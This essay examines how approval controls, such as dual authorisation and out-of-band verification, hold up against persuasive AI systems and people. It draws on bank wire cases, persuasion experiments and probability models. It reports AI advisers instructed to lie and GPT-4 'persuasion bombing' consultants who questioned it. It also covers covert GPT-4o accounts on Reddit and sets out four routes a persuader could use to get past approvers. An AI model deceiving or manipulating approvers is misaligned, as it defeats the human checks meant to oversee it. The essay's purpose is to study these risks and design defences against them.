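# How well institutional checks resist persuasive AI systems and persuasive people

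## Institutional checks and what a persuader must get past

Institutional checks are rules that keep one person from making a dangerous or costly decision alone. A bank will not send a large payment on one clerk's word, and armed forces require two people to give the correct command before a nuclear weapon fires. People usually justify such rules as a way to catch mistakes and thieves, but the rules also face persuaders. A persuader is a single actor, human or AI, who tries, without bribery or break-ins, to talk an institution's approvers into a decision that its own rules would reject. An approver is anyone whose consent the decision needs.

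### A transfer from request to execution

Suppose a manufacturing company asks its bank to wire $20 million to a supplier it has never paid before. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's service for large transfers, can carry it, since it accepts single payments of up to one cent less than $1 billion. *Wire Transfers* (2024), the module that Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examiners use to inspect a bank's wire operations, describes settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". Nearly all the protection therefore has to come before the money moves. The module's controls give a fair picture of that protection in a fully equipped bank, though not every bank will have them all.

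The bank first checks that the request comes from the company. If it arrives online, the company's employee logs in and may have to give a second proof of identity. If it arrives on paper, the bank can compare signatures and may also require tests or call-backs. In a separate list of questions, FDIC examiners check whether the bank requires these extra steps and whether it keeps a current record of who may sign for the customer. A clerk then enters the order, and software checks it against the clerk's and the customer's dollar limits and the permitted hours and countries. A payment to a new supplier also goes through a special procedure for first-time recipients.

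Next, a second employee, who has their own dollar limit, reviews and releases the order. Someone else controls access to the system, and that person should neither enter nor approve payments. Monitoring tools look for activity that is unusual for this customer, and an employee reviews the alerts. Then the order goes to Fedwire and the money leaves the bank. Staff later reconcile the payments against independent records, which will show what happened but will not recover the $20 million.

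The kinds of check discussed here are easy to confuse. Layered approval sends a decision through a sequence of approvers, each of whom can stop it. Dual authorisation, also known as the four-eyes principle or two-person rule, requires two people to consent before an action can happen. Separation of duties divides a task so that whoever proposes or prepares an action cannot also approve it. If two managers must sign every payment but one of them also drafted it, the firm has dual authorisation without separation of duties, because that manager is approving their own work.

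Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a channel that the requester did not supply and does not control. For example, a bank that receives a request by letter calls the number in its own files instead of the one on the letter. Hibernia Bank offers out-of-band verification to business customers as one layer of security, alongside dual authorisation from separate devices.

### What the designers were guarding against

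The most basic reason to have a second person check work is to catch mistakes. If a clerk types an extra zero, a colleague checking the order may notice it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* lists this benefit and another, which is that a dishonest employee who cannot complete a transaction alone has to find a partner. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) describes preventing fraud and errors as by far the dominant security issue in commercial organisations.

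Official standards have focused on those two worries. NIST, the US standards institute, includes dual authorisation in its catalogue of security controls. The entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, says the control reduces insider threats and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of guidelines for banks and their supervisors, warns that giving the same people conflicting duties may lead to the concealment of losses, errors or "other inappropriate actions". It recommends several traditional controls, including a rule that employees stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. This holiday rule is useful against a thief who has to keep updating false records, but does little about a colleague who sincerely believes that a bad payment is a good one.

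*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the GAO, the US congressional audit office, also addresses the risk that managers will override controls. To reduce that risk, the GAO wants different people to hold authority over an operation, custody of what it handles and responsibility for the accounts. It acknowledges that this cannot absolutely prevent override, because two or more employees may collude.

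Collusion is the admitted weak point of all these checks, and the designers had reason to tolerate it because recruiting an accomplice is dangerous. The colleague who hears the proposal may refuse, report it, or demand a share, and anyone who agrees knows that discovery could mean prison. Persuasion removes most of that danger. The persuader gets the second signature from someone who does not know that anything is wrong, and so feels no guilt and has nothing to confess. The records look the same as they would if the two had colluded. Rotating the duty may still break up a slowly built friendship, but it does little if the same story would convince whoever is on shift.

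The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave a classic statement of the two-key idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that once different people hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. They credited the observation to R. Needham and gave bank safe-deposit boxes as an example. The claim is correct, but the word "single" limits it. It doesn't cover one lie that reaches both key-holders, or two lies from the same liar. Saltzer and Schroeder also cautioned against using a device that merely prevents mistakes where another user might mount a systematic attack. Evidence that a second signature reliably catches typing errors therefore doesn't show that it would stop someone who studies the signatories.

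Out-of-band verification comes closest to a defence against deception, but it addresses only deception about who is asking. In the case behind the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), criminals convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband in 2018 to move £700,000, in two payments, to what the couple believed were "safe accounts" in the United Arab Emirates. The couple gave the instructions in person at a branch. Her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before, which helped the criminals past the one question that might have exposed them. Before each payment, a bank employee telephoned Mrs Philipp, and she confirmed it. The calls correctly established that the customer was giving the order, but she was giving it because she had been deceived.

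The court held unanimously that the bank had owed her no duty to refuse. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a bank must carry out its customer's clear instruction, and the "wisdom or risks" of the payment are not its concern. The position differs when an agent, such as a company's employee, gives the order and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the company. Then the bank must make inquiries first, because nobody gives an agent authority to defraud them. The law, like the telephone call, was looking for missing authority. (An Act that became law in June 2023, two weeks before the judgment, provides for compulsory reimbursement of victims of this type of fraud, though not for international payments like these.)

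### The price of refusing

Under the same judgment, Barclays would have breached its duty if it had declined a clear and valid instruction. Every check can produce false approvals, which let through something the institution should have refused, and false rejections, which block something it should have approved. A bank could eliminate false approvals by sending no wires, but it would lose its customers.

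One of the easier ways for a persuader to get a bad request approved is to make the approver afraid of wrongly rejecting a good one. The persuader warns that the supplier will walk away, the factory will stop, and the approver will have to explain why. The tactic works because such warnings are sometimes true. In its entry on dual authorisation, as given by myctrl.tools, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, but a persuader will try to make the request fit it.

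The deeper reason nobody designed these checks mainly against persuasion is that an approver's job is to be open to it. If the company explains that the new supplier makes a part nobody else makes, and produces the contract, the approver ought to change their mind. An approver whom no argument could move would block people with good reasons as well as those without them. The institution needs approvers who respond to good reasons and resist other means of persuasion, so it matters what those other means are.

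### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the broad term for any influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

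Forging a contract is deception, but manipulation can happen without any lie. For example, an employee may state only facts in a doubtful request but save it for late on Friday, when the approver wants to go home.

Coercion is not a form of persuasion on this scheme. It moves people by "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat to their bodily safety. Exploitation, which means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, is not persuasion either. The line between coercion and persuasion is blurry in a workplace. A manager might tell an approver that the board will remember who held up this deal. The remark threatens nobody's safety, and the approver could in theory still refuse, but it would be odd to call the remark an argument.

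El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasive and manipulative AI outputs by their likely effects on people, not by the system's intentions. This matters for institutions because an assistant whose summaries reliably mislead an approver can count as manipulative without anyone having to settle whether it meant to mislead.

The other is that rational persuasion can still end in harm when the facts are incomplete. Their example is a person who, on good advice, gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An approver whose file is missing a page is in the same position. If the persuader removed the page, that was manipulation, and the same researchers list cherry-picking among the techniques they map. If a colleague passed on the incomplete file in good faith, that was rational persuasion. The approver sees the same file either way and reasons just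 as well from it. Training people to recognise manipulation will not help much here, because the file may show no sign of it.

### Four routes past the approvers

A persuader who wants the $20 million sent has four broad ways to get there. Real attempts often combine them.

The most direct approach is to convince each approver in turn. The persuader has to succeed with the clerk, then with the employee who releases the payment, then with whoever reviews the alert, and failing with any of them stops the transfer. Layered approval seems to require this approach, and extra approvers look most useful against it. The persuader does have one advantage, the freedom to give each approver a different argument. Approvers who never discuss what they were told will not find out that the arguments conflict.

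It takes less work to convince one approver and use that person's authority to win over the rest than to convince each one separately. If the finance director has signed, a junior employee may consider the question settled and treat the remaining signatures as a formality, so that four signatures reflect only one person's judgement. This resembles the management override that concerns the GAO, except that the director may be honest and just the first person fooled.

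Careful approvers ask for confirmation, which a persuader can fake with a forged letter from the supplier or a message from a sockpuppet, a false identity run by someone who pretends to be an unconnected person. A persuader can also fake the second approval itself. The FFIEC (2016), the joint council of US bank regulators, warned that attackers had obtained valid operator credentials with the authority to create, approve and submit payment messages. An intruder with those credentials does not need to persuade a second employee, because the system records the intruder's approval as that employee's. FDIC examiners look for a related weakness when they check that nobody who may send wires has more than one set of credentials. Out-of-band verification, such as a telephone call, protects well against faked confirmation as long as the person who picks up the telephone has not already been convinced.

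The last route is to control the information that all the approvers use. Suppose that somebody altered the new supplier's bank details in the company's records a month before the request. Each approver compares the order with the record and finds that they match. The approvers can work separately, conscientiously and without any pressure, and still all reach the same wrong answer. A fifth approver who consults the same record would not catch the error. Checking against a source that the persuader could not have altered would help. The FDIC list includes reconciliation against independent information, but in a wire transfer the money has usually left by that stage.

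### What an AI persuader changes

People have used all four routes without computers, but an AI system changes how much effort they take. It does not tire of an approver who keeps refusing, and it can talk to every approver at once while keeping its conversations consistent, or inconsistent in whatever way is useful. El-Sayed and colleagues point to three things that set persuasion by generative AI apart: the system can adjust its approach to each reply, it can shift a person's views over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and it produces far more conversation than any human will review. How persuasive such systems are has to be measured, but their position inside the institution may matter as much as their eloquence. A human fraudster has to contact the clerk, the director and the reviewer. An assistant that all three use to summarise documents and draft replies is already in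 contact with them, at their own request, and handles material before each approval. The GAO tells managers who rely on AI to inform or execute decisions to control the risks in its data sources and in how it processes them. That is sensible advice about bad data, but an assistant with good data still selects what goes into the summary.

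## How strongly AI systems persuade, in experiments and at work

As recently as 2025, AI systems seemed to persuade about as well as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference, as Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. The analysis did find that people tended to write more vividly and personally, while large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, relied more on analysis and information. Newer models have since become more persuasive than people, at least in laboratory conversations.

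### Contests against skilled persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who had a record of persuading others. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, registered its plans before collecting the data. It ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The team first released the work in June 2026 under a slightly different title.

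In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that conversation alone would cause. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

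The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

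The table gives the results in percentage points. The first four rows combine data from the first three experiments, while the AI's lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
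| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Because an average can hide a few very persuasive people, the researchers also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, and none outperformed the AI systems. The best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The share who changed sides is more useful to an institution than the average shift, because an approver has to say yes or no. However, the survey participants gave up nothing by changing sides and had no duty to resist persuasion.

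Changing a stated opinion costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch thinks the researchers overstate this result, since giving away a fraction of a pound may not tell us much about larger decisions. That is a fair reason not to apply the threefold figure elsewhere, but the experiment does show that the AI's advantage extended beyond questionnaire answers to donations.

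In September 2026 the team followed up with the participants. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, though its main finding, that most of the effect fades, does not favour their headline result.

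The fading is a serious weakness for an election campaign, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a payment approved, because the approver of a $20 million wire only has to stay convinced until the money leaves. A compulsory delay before approval would help if persuasion wears off quickly. But Hackenburg and colleagues took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the follow-up months later, so we can't tell from their data whether waiting overnight would be enough.

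### The volume of information

In the first experiment, the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to human speed and length, at about 92 seconds and 55 words a reply. They also coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

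The coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. They still lost to the AI at full speed by 4.1 points. Against the restricted AI, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no remaining difference between human and AI persuaders. The Decoder reported a similar pattern in an earlier study of more than 91,000 conversations, in which each extra factual statement added about 0.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect.

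Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. How much participants suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up (a correlation of 0.05). In the earlier study, the most persuasive models were also the least accurate.

Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, we can be fairly confident that limiting speed and length together removes the AI's advantage in this setting. The evidence that the number of claims explains it is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomize the number of claims, and the restricted AI also left people feeling less understood and enjoying the conversation less. The experiment also doesn't show whether speed or length mattered more.

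An institution could impose similar limits, such as requiring each request to fit on one page and allowing the requester to answer questions only at fixed times. An advantage of such rules is that they don't depend on approvers being unusually shrewd. MIT Sloan has described a related experiment with the consultancy Accenture, which found that deliberately slowing down AI-assisted work could improve accuracy and reduce uncritical acceptance of AI output.

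Persuaders would still have a good deal of influence under these limits, though. The restricted AI matched the coached debaters, who moved people by almost ten points. A cap on each message would do little against a persuader who sends forty messages or attaches a 200-page appendix, so the cap would have to cover everything the requester submits about the case. The limit would also remove true claims along with false ones, so some good requests would fail because the approver never saw the reasons for them. The institution can prevent some of these failures by limiting the requester's arguments while letting the approver look up records that the requester doesn't control.

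A one-page limit would slow down an AI that argues with approvers directly. But if an AI assistant summarises the case for them, the limit could make approvers more dependent on it, because the shorter the document, the more it matters what the assistant leaves out.

### Assistants with a bad record

Unlike questions of political opinion, many of the questions an approver faces have right answers, such as whether a supplier exists. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested persuasion on questions with right answers, mostly puzzles in physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

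In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, it gave some participants only right answers and others only wrong ones. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers also varied whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

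| Participants on the fifth question | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People as unsure as those in the first two rows would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, so those rows are less alarming than they look. The last two rows are harder to dismiss, because these participants had given the right answer with an average confidence of 95% and the assistant was arguing for the wrong one. Without feedback, the assistant with the worse record did ten points better than the other, a gap that could easily be chance.

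Approvers rarely get feedback as fast and clear as these participants did. A bank may not hear about a fraudulent payment until the customer complains, and an approver who turns down a good request may never find out that it was good. It is safest to assume that most approvers work under the conditions in the rows without feedback. An institution could provide feedback by regularly giving staff test cases with known answers and showing them how the assistant did.

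In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other paid participants, not experts. Across all the questions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. The AI persuaded 90% of participants on the last question if it had been right on all four earlier ones, but 55% if it had been right on only two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

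Participants trusted the AI from the first question, which suggests that an AI persuader may not need to spend months earning trust. Most of the effect of the AI's track record seems to come from errors destroying that trust, and there is only tentative evidence that a perfect record adds to it. An assistant that has processed routine invoices without a visible mistake may already have nearly all the credibility it needs to get a bad invoice approved.

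Knowing the subject helps people resist persuasion. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that an AI would talk 82% of participants out of a correct answer they held with 50% confidence, but 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. People were also easier to persuade of true answers, but in the fourth experiment the AI won agreement for false answers on 63% of final questions, almost as often as human advisers did for true ones (65%).

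In the third experiment, some participants saw only a line giving the assistant's answer, with no conversation. They adopted that answer 17% of the time on the final question, compared with 42% for participants who had a conversation. An institution might therefore consider showing approvers an assistant's verdict without letting them discuss it with the assistant. But discussion also helped people tell good advice from bad. On the earlier questions, without feedback, people who talked with the assistant adopted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones, while people who saw only its answers showed no such preference for true ones.

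Even participants who noticed that the assistant was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. An institution that mistakes a manipulative assistant for a mediocre one will probably ask for better software when it should reopen the approvals that the assistant influenced.

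### Consultants who checked the answer

All these persuaders were told to persuade, and that affects what they write. Google DeepMind (2026) counted manipulative tactics in its own experiments and found the most when researchers explicitly told the models to use them. An ordinary AI office assistant is not told to persuade.

A study of staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) casts doubt on this. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues at several business schools describe how consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when people tried to check its work. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an account of the study for MIT Sloan, gives the number of consultants as 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs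 Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The smaller group may be the part of the larger one that tried to check the answers.

When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. Kellogg and her colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

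The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that their task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might reasonably defend the same analysis against a professor. The first objection is sound, since GPT-4's behaviour is poor evidence about systems three years newer. The second may be mistaken. The task resembles the business problem in an earlier GPT-4 experiment with 758 consultants. BCG reports that the consultants' problem did have a "right" answer, and that the researchers in that experiment expected GPT-4 to mislead people about it.

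Downes is right that defending a conclusion is not a fault in itself, since an approver who questions a sound request wants to hear a good defence of it. But if the reply would be much the same whether or not the request was sound, the approver learns nothing by asking. Jones and colleagues found that their AI advisers almost never abandoned a true answer (once in 1,467 conversations), but abandoned a false one in 11% of the conversations where the participant had started out disagreeing. When an adviser did abandon its answer, which was rare, that was therefore an excellent sign that the answer was wrong. GPT-5 never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped some of the questions on which false answers were hardest to defend. Approvers who rely on catching the assistant in a contradiction may have fewer chances to do so as models improve.

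Walsh's account is also mostly about what the model wrote. Walsh quotes Randazzo as saying that people end up persuaded or worn down, but gives no figure for how many accepted a bad recommendation. Without that figure, the study is good evidence that questioning an AI can lead to more attempts at persuasion, but weaker evidence that those attempts work.

The article gives practical advice that doesn't depend on the missing number. It recommends checking facts outside the chat, which extends out-of-band verification from a request's sender to its content. It also suggests using other AI systems as critics, which helps only if the first system can't persuade them too.

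Another recommendation is to train staff to recognise persuasive tactics, but a short lesson may not be enough. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a guide to checking AI judgements, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. Removing another safeguard because the approvers have taken a course would be unwise, especially where fatigue from handling many requests may undo what they learned.

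### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

Linch argues that if AI systems out-persuaded professionals, their influence ought to be easier to see by now, and guesses that current systems rank somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. Linch accepts that AI did better in the experiments but gives more weight to its apparently modest effects in the world. The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured short text conversations between strangers, while Linch's definition also includes building relationships, attracting attention and influencing whole populations.

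Linch also describes a case where AI may have been more persuasive outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts outperformed about 98% of real users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated written arguments of a similar kind, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure slightly different things. But the Reddit accounts could lie freely about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor, so laboratory tests that forbid such lies may underestimate what a dishonest persuader can do.

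The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found gives the sceptics some support, but the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Their results therefore don't settle the concern, which El-Sayed and colleagues raised, that an AI will shift people's views gradually in steps too small to notice. Even if gradual persuasion proved weak, that would offer limited reassurance about approvals, because an assistant that summarises payment requests only has to change the approver's view of one request, not their general outlook.

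An AI trying to persuade the public also has trouble reaching people and holding their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that log-in and verification systems may keep an AI away from its targets, and that people outside a paid survey seldom give a stranger 14 minutes of sustained attention. Both obstacles are much weaker inside an institution, where the AI assistant already has access and the approver is paid to give it their attention.

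Approvers have defences that survey participants lack. They can consult a colleague or look at the customer's history, and they may lose their job over a bad decision. They can also refuse a request they cannot argue against, whereas a participant who cannot answer the AI's case for a policy has little reason left to oppose it. For example, a clerk asked to make an urgent payment can say that the rules require a telephone call first. If the clerk sticks to that rule, the request to skip the call will fail, however persuasive it is. It is not known how often clerks stick to the rule under that kind of pressure.

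None of these experimenters tested people with real authority to approve something costly. The consultants did realistic work, but on a fictitious company. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a preregistered experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) on whether teachers correct an AI's wrong grades. That comes closer to an approver's job, although it involves noticing an error rather than resisting a persuader who argues back.

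A direct test would send a mix of good and bad requests through the usual channels to staff who approve payments or access. An AI would argue for some of the requests but not others. The staff would keep their normal records, rules and colleagues. The researchers would stop any bad approval before it took effect, and would need to count false rejections as well as false approvals.

Until someone runs such a test, an institution can't reliably use a 13-point shift in political opinion to estimate how likely its own approver is to sign. It can reasonably plan for a capable AI to sometimes convince a conscientious approver, and to do so more often when the approver is unsure or has only the AI's information. The experiments also tested each persuader on one person at a time, so they don't directly measure how much harder persuasion becomes when a second person must agree.

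## How much protection each added approver gives

Suppose a persuader arguing for a bad request convinces any one approver with probability 0.2. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for real approvers. If convincing one approver makes it no easier to convince the next, the probabilities multiply. A request that needs two approvals is approved with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, one that needs three with probability 0.008, and one that needs five with probability 0.0003, or about once in 3,000 attempts. For n independent approvers, each convinced with probability p, the probability of approval is pⁿ.

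Approvers in the same institution are rarely independent, so each extra signature probably removes less than the four-fifths of the remaining risk that this calculation suggests.

### Approvers who are fooled together

Approvers who share information, training, incentives or a boss tend to be fooled together. The correlation ρ between two approvers' answers runs from 0, when one's answer has no bearing on the other's, to 1, when they always give the same answer. If each approver passes a bad request with probability p, both pass it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, that probability is 0.12, three times the 0.04 for independent approvers.

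With more than two approvers, the answer also depends on how the correlation arises. A common choice is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that some bad requests are more convincing than others, with their strength following a beta distribution, and that approvers judge any given request independently. At an average of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, about 59% of bad requests have less than a one-in-ten chance with any given approver, while about 4% have better than a nine-in-ten chance. The first approver stops most of the feeble ones, so those that reach the second are unusually strong. After k approvers have agreed, the next one agrees with probability

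(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ).

In this example the first approver agrees with probability 0.2, the second with 0.6, the third with 0.73 and the fifth with 0.84. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that a bad request gets past everyone.

| Approvers who must all agree | Independent | Beta-binomial, correlation 0.1 | Beta-binomial, correlation 0.5 | Shared source, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
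| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0035 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 | 0.034 | 0.100 |

A correlation of 0.1 between approvers, which an institution might never notice, makes five approvers about eleven times as likely to fail as five independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes nine approvers to do better than two independent ones.

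The correlation is also 0.5 in the last column, but it has a different cause. Half the time, all the approvers rely on one source, such as a supplier record that the persuader may have altered, so they all give the same answer. The rest of the time they judge independently. The risk is then ρp + (1 − ρ)pⁿ, and no number of approvers brings it below 0.1. Five copies of one AI model might come close to this case. To work out what a fifth approver would add, an institution therefore needs to know why its approvers agree as well as how often two of them do.

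### Repeated attempts

A persuader who fails can try again. If each attempt to persuade two independent approvers succeeds with probability 0.04, the probability that at least one of ten separate attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34. With seventeen attempts, it passes one half. A human fraudster risks exposure with each attempt, but an AI system that drafts every request in a department could make seventeen attempts in a morning.

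Protection also depends on what happens after a refusal, which can matter more than the number of approvers. If the persuader can approach each approver up to ten times, with a 0.2 chance of success each time, and keeps every approval already won, each approver gives way with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The persuader then wins over both of two approvers with probability 0.80, and all of five with probability 0.57. If any refusal instead sends the request back to the start, the probability of winning over all five in fifty fresh attempts is only about 0.016.

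These figures assume that attempts are independent. An approver who remembers refusing a similar request last week will probably be warier, but the persuader may have learned what to change. Keeping refused requests on file where later approvers can see them helps the approvers. Refusing without giving reasons would make it harder for the persuader to improve the request, but also for honest people to correct a mistake.

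### The good requests that extra approvers lose

Approvers also reject some good requests. If each approver independently passes a good request with probability 0.9, two will both pass it with probability 0.81, and five will all pass it with probability 0.59. A bank that required approval from all five would reject about 41% of its honest customers' payments.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of decision-makers affects an organisation's errors. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass one bureau and then another. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to a second, and either can accept it. If each decision-maker accepts a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). If each approver accepts 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones, the hierarchy passes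 81% of good requests and 4% of bad ones, while the polyarchy passes 99% and 36%. An institution whose rules describe a hierarchy can become a polyarchy by accident if a requester refused by one manager can ask another.

Which arrangement is better depends on how many requests are good and what each kind of error costs. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 requests are good and 100 are bad. One approver passes 8,910 good requests and 20 bad ones. Adding a second reduces these to 8,019 and 4, losing 891 good requests to stop 16 bad ones. That is worthwhile if a false approval costs more than about 56 times as much as a false rejection. For a third approver the ratio has to exceed about 250, and for a fifth about 5,000. An order for office chairs doesn't justify even a second approver. An irrevocable $20 million wire may well justify a fifth, since an honest customer whom the bank wrongly refuses can usually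 come back the next day with better documents.

Correlation between approvers reduces both the share of good requests they reject and the protection they add, because highly correlated approvers behave more like a single approver. If their answers on good requests follow the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5, five approvers pass 79% of good requests, compared with 59% if their answers were independent. An institution that adds approvers and gets few complaints from honest requesters may therefore not have added much protection.

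Adding an approver may also change the chance that each one gives way. When Sah and Stiglitz let decision-makers choose how strict to be, the bureaus in a hierarchy were less strict than the firms in a polyarchy, because the upper bureau rechecks the lower one's decisions and the lower one has already checked what the upper one sees. Relaxing in this way is the best policy for an organisation that also wants to keep good projects. But if two approvers each relax until a bad request has a 45% chance of getting past each of them, instead of 20%, the pair is no safer than one strict approver, because 0.45² is about 0.2. A persuader benefits from these relaxed standards, which the institution chose with ordinary mistakes in mind.

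A committee can avoid some of this trade-off. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, looked for the best committee size and level of consensus, weighing both kinds of error against the cost of review. If any two of three independent approvers must agree, a bad request gets through with probability 0.104 and a good one with probability 0.972, both better than a single approver's 0.2 and 0.9. Majority rule looks excellent against random mistakes but does much worse against somebody who controls what each member sees.

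### When the persuader chooses the evidence

So far we have treated the chance of convincing an approver as fixed, but a persuader can often raise it by choosing the evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a persuader can gain this way without lying when the listener reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor addressing a judge, but it applies equally well to the sponsor of a proposal addressing an approver.

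The sponsor and the approver both know that 30% of proposals like this one are sound. The approver considers a false approval and a false rejection equally bad, and so approves whenever the proposal is at least 50% likely to be sound. The sponsor wants approval whether or not the proposal is sound. The sponsor chooses how to investigate the proposal, including which tests to run and which questions to ask an expert, and must report the result truthfully. The approver knows what the sponsor chose and why.

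Without an investigation, the approver refuses every proposal. If the investigation reveals the truth, the approver approves the 30% of proposals that are sound. The sponsor does best with an investigation in which, out of 100 proposals, all 30 sound ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A proposal that passes is then 50% likely to be sound, which is just enough for the approver to approve it. The approver therefore approves 60 of the 100 proposals, knowing that half of them are unsound.

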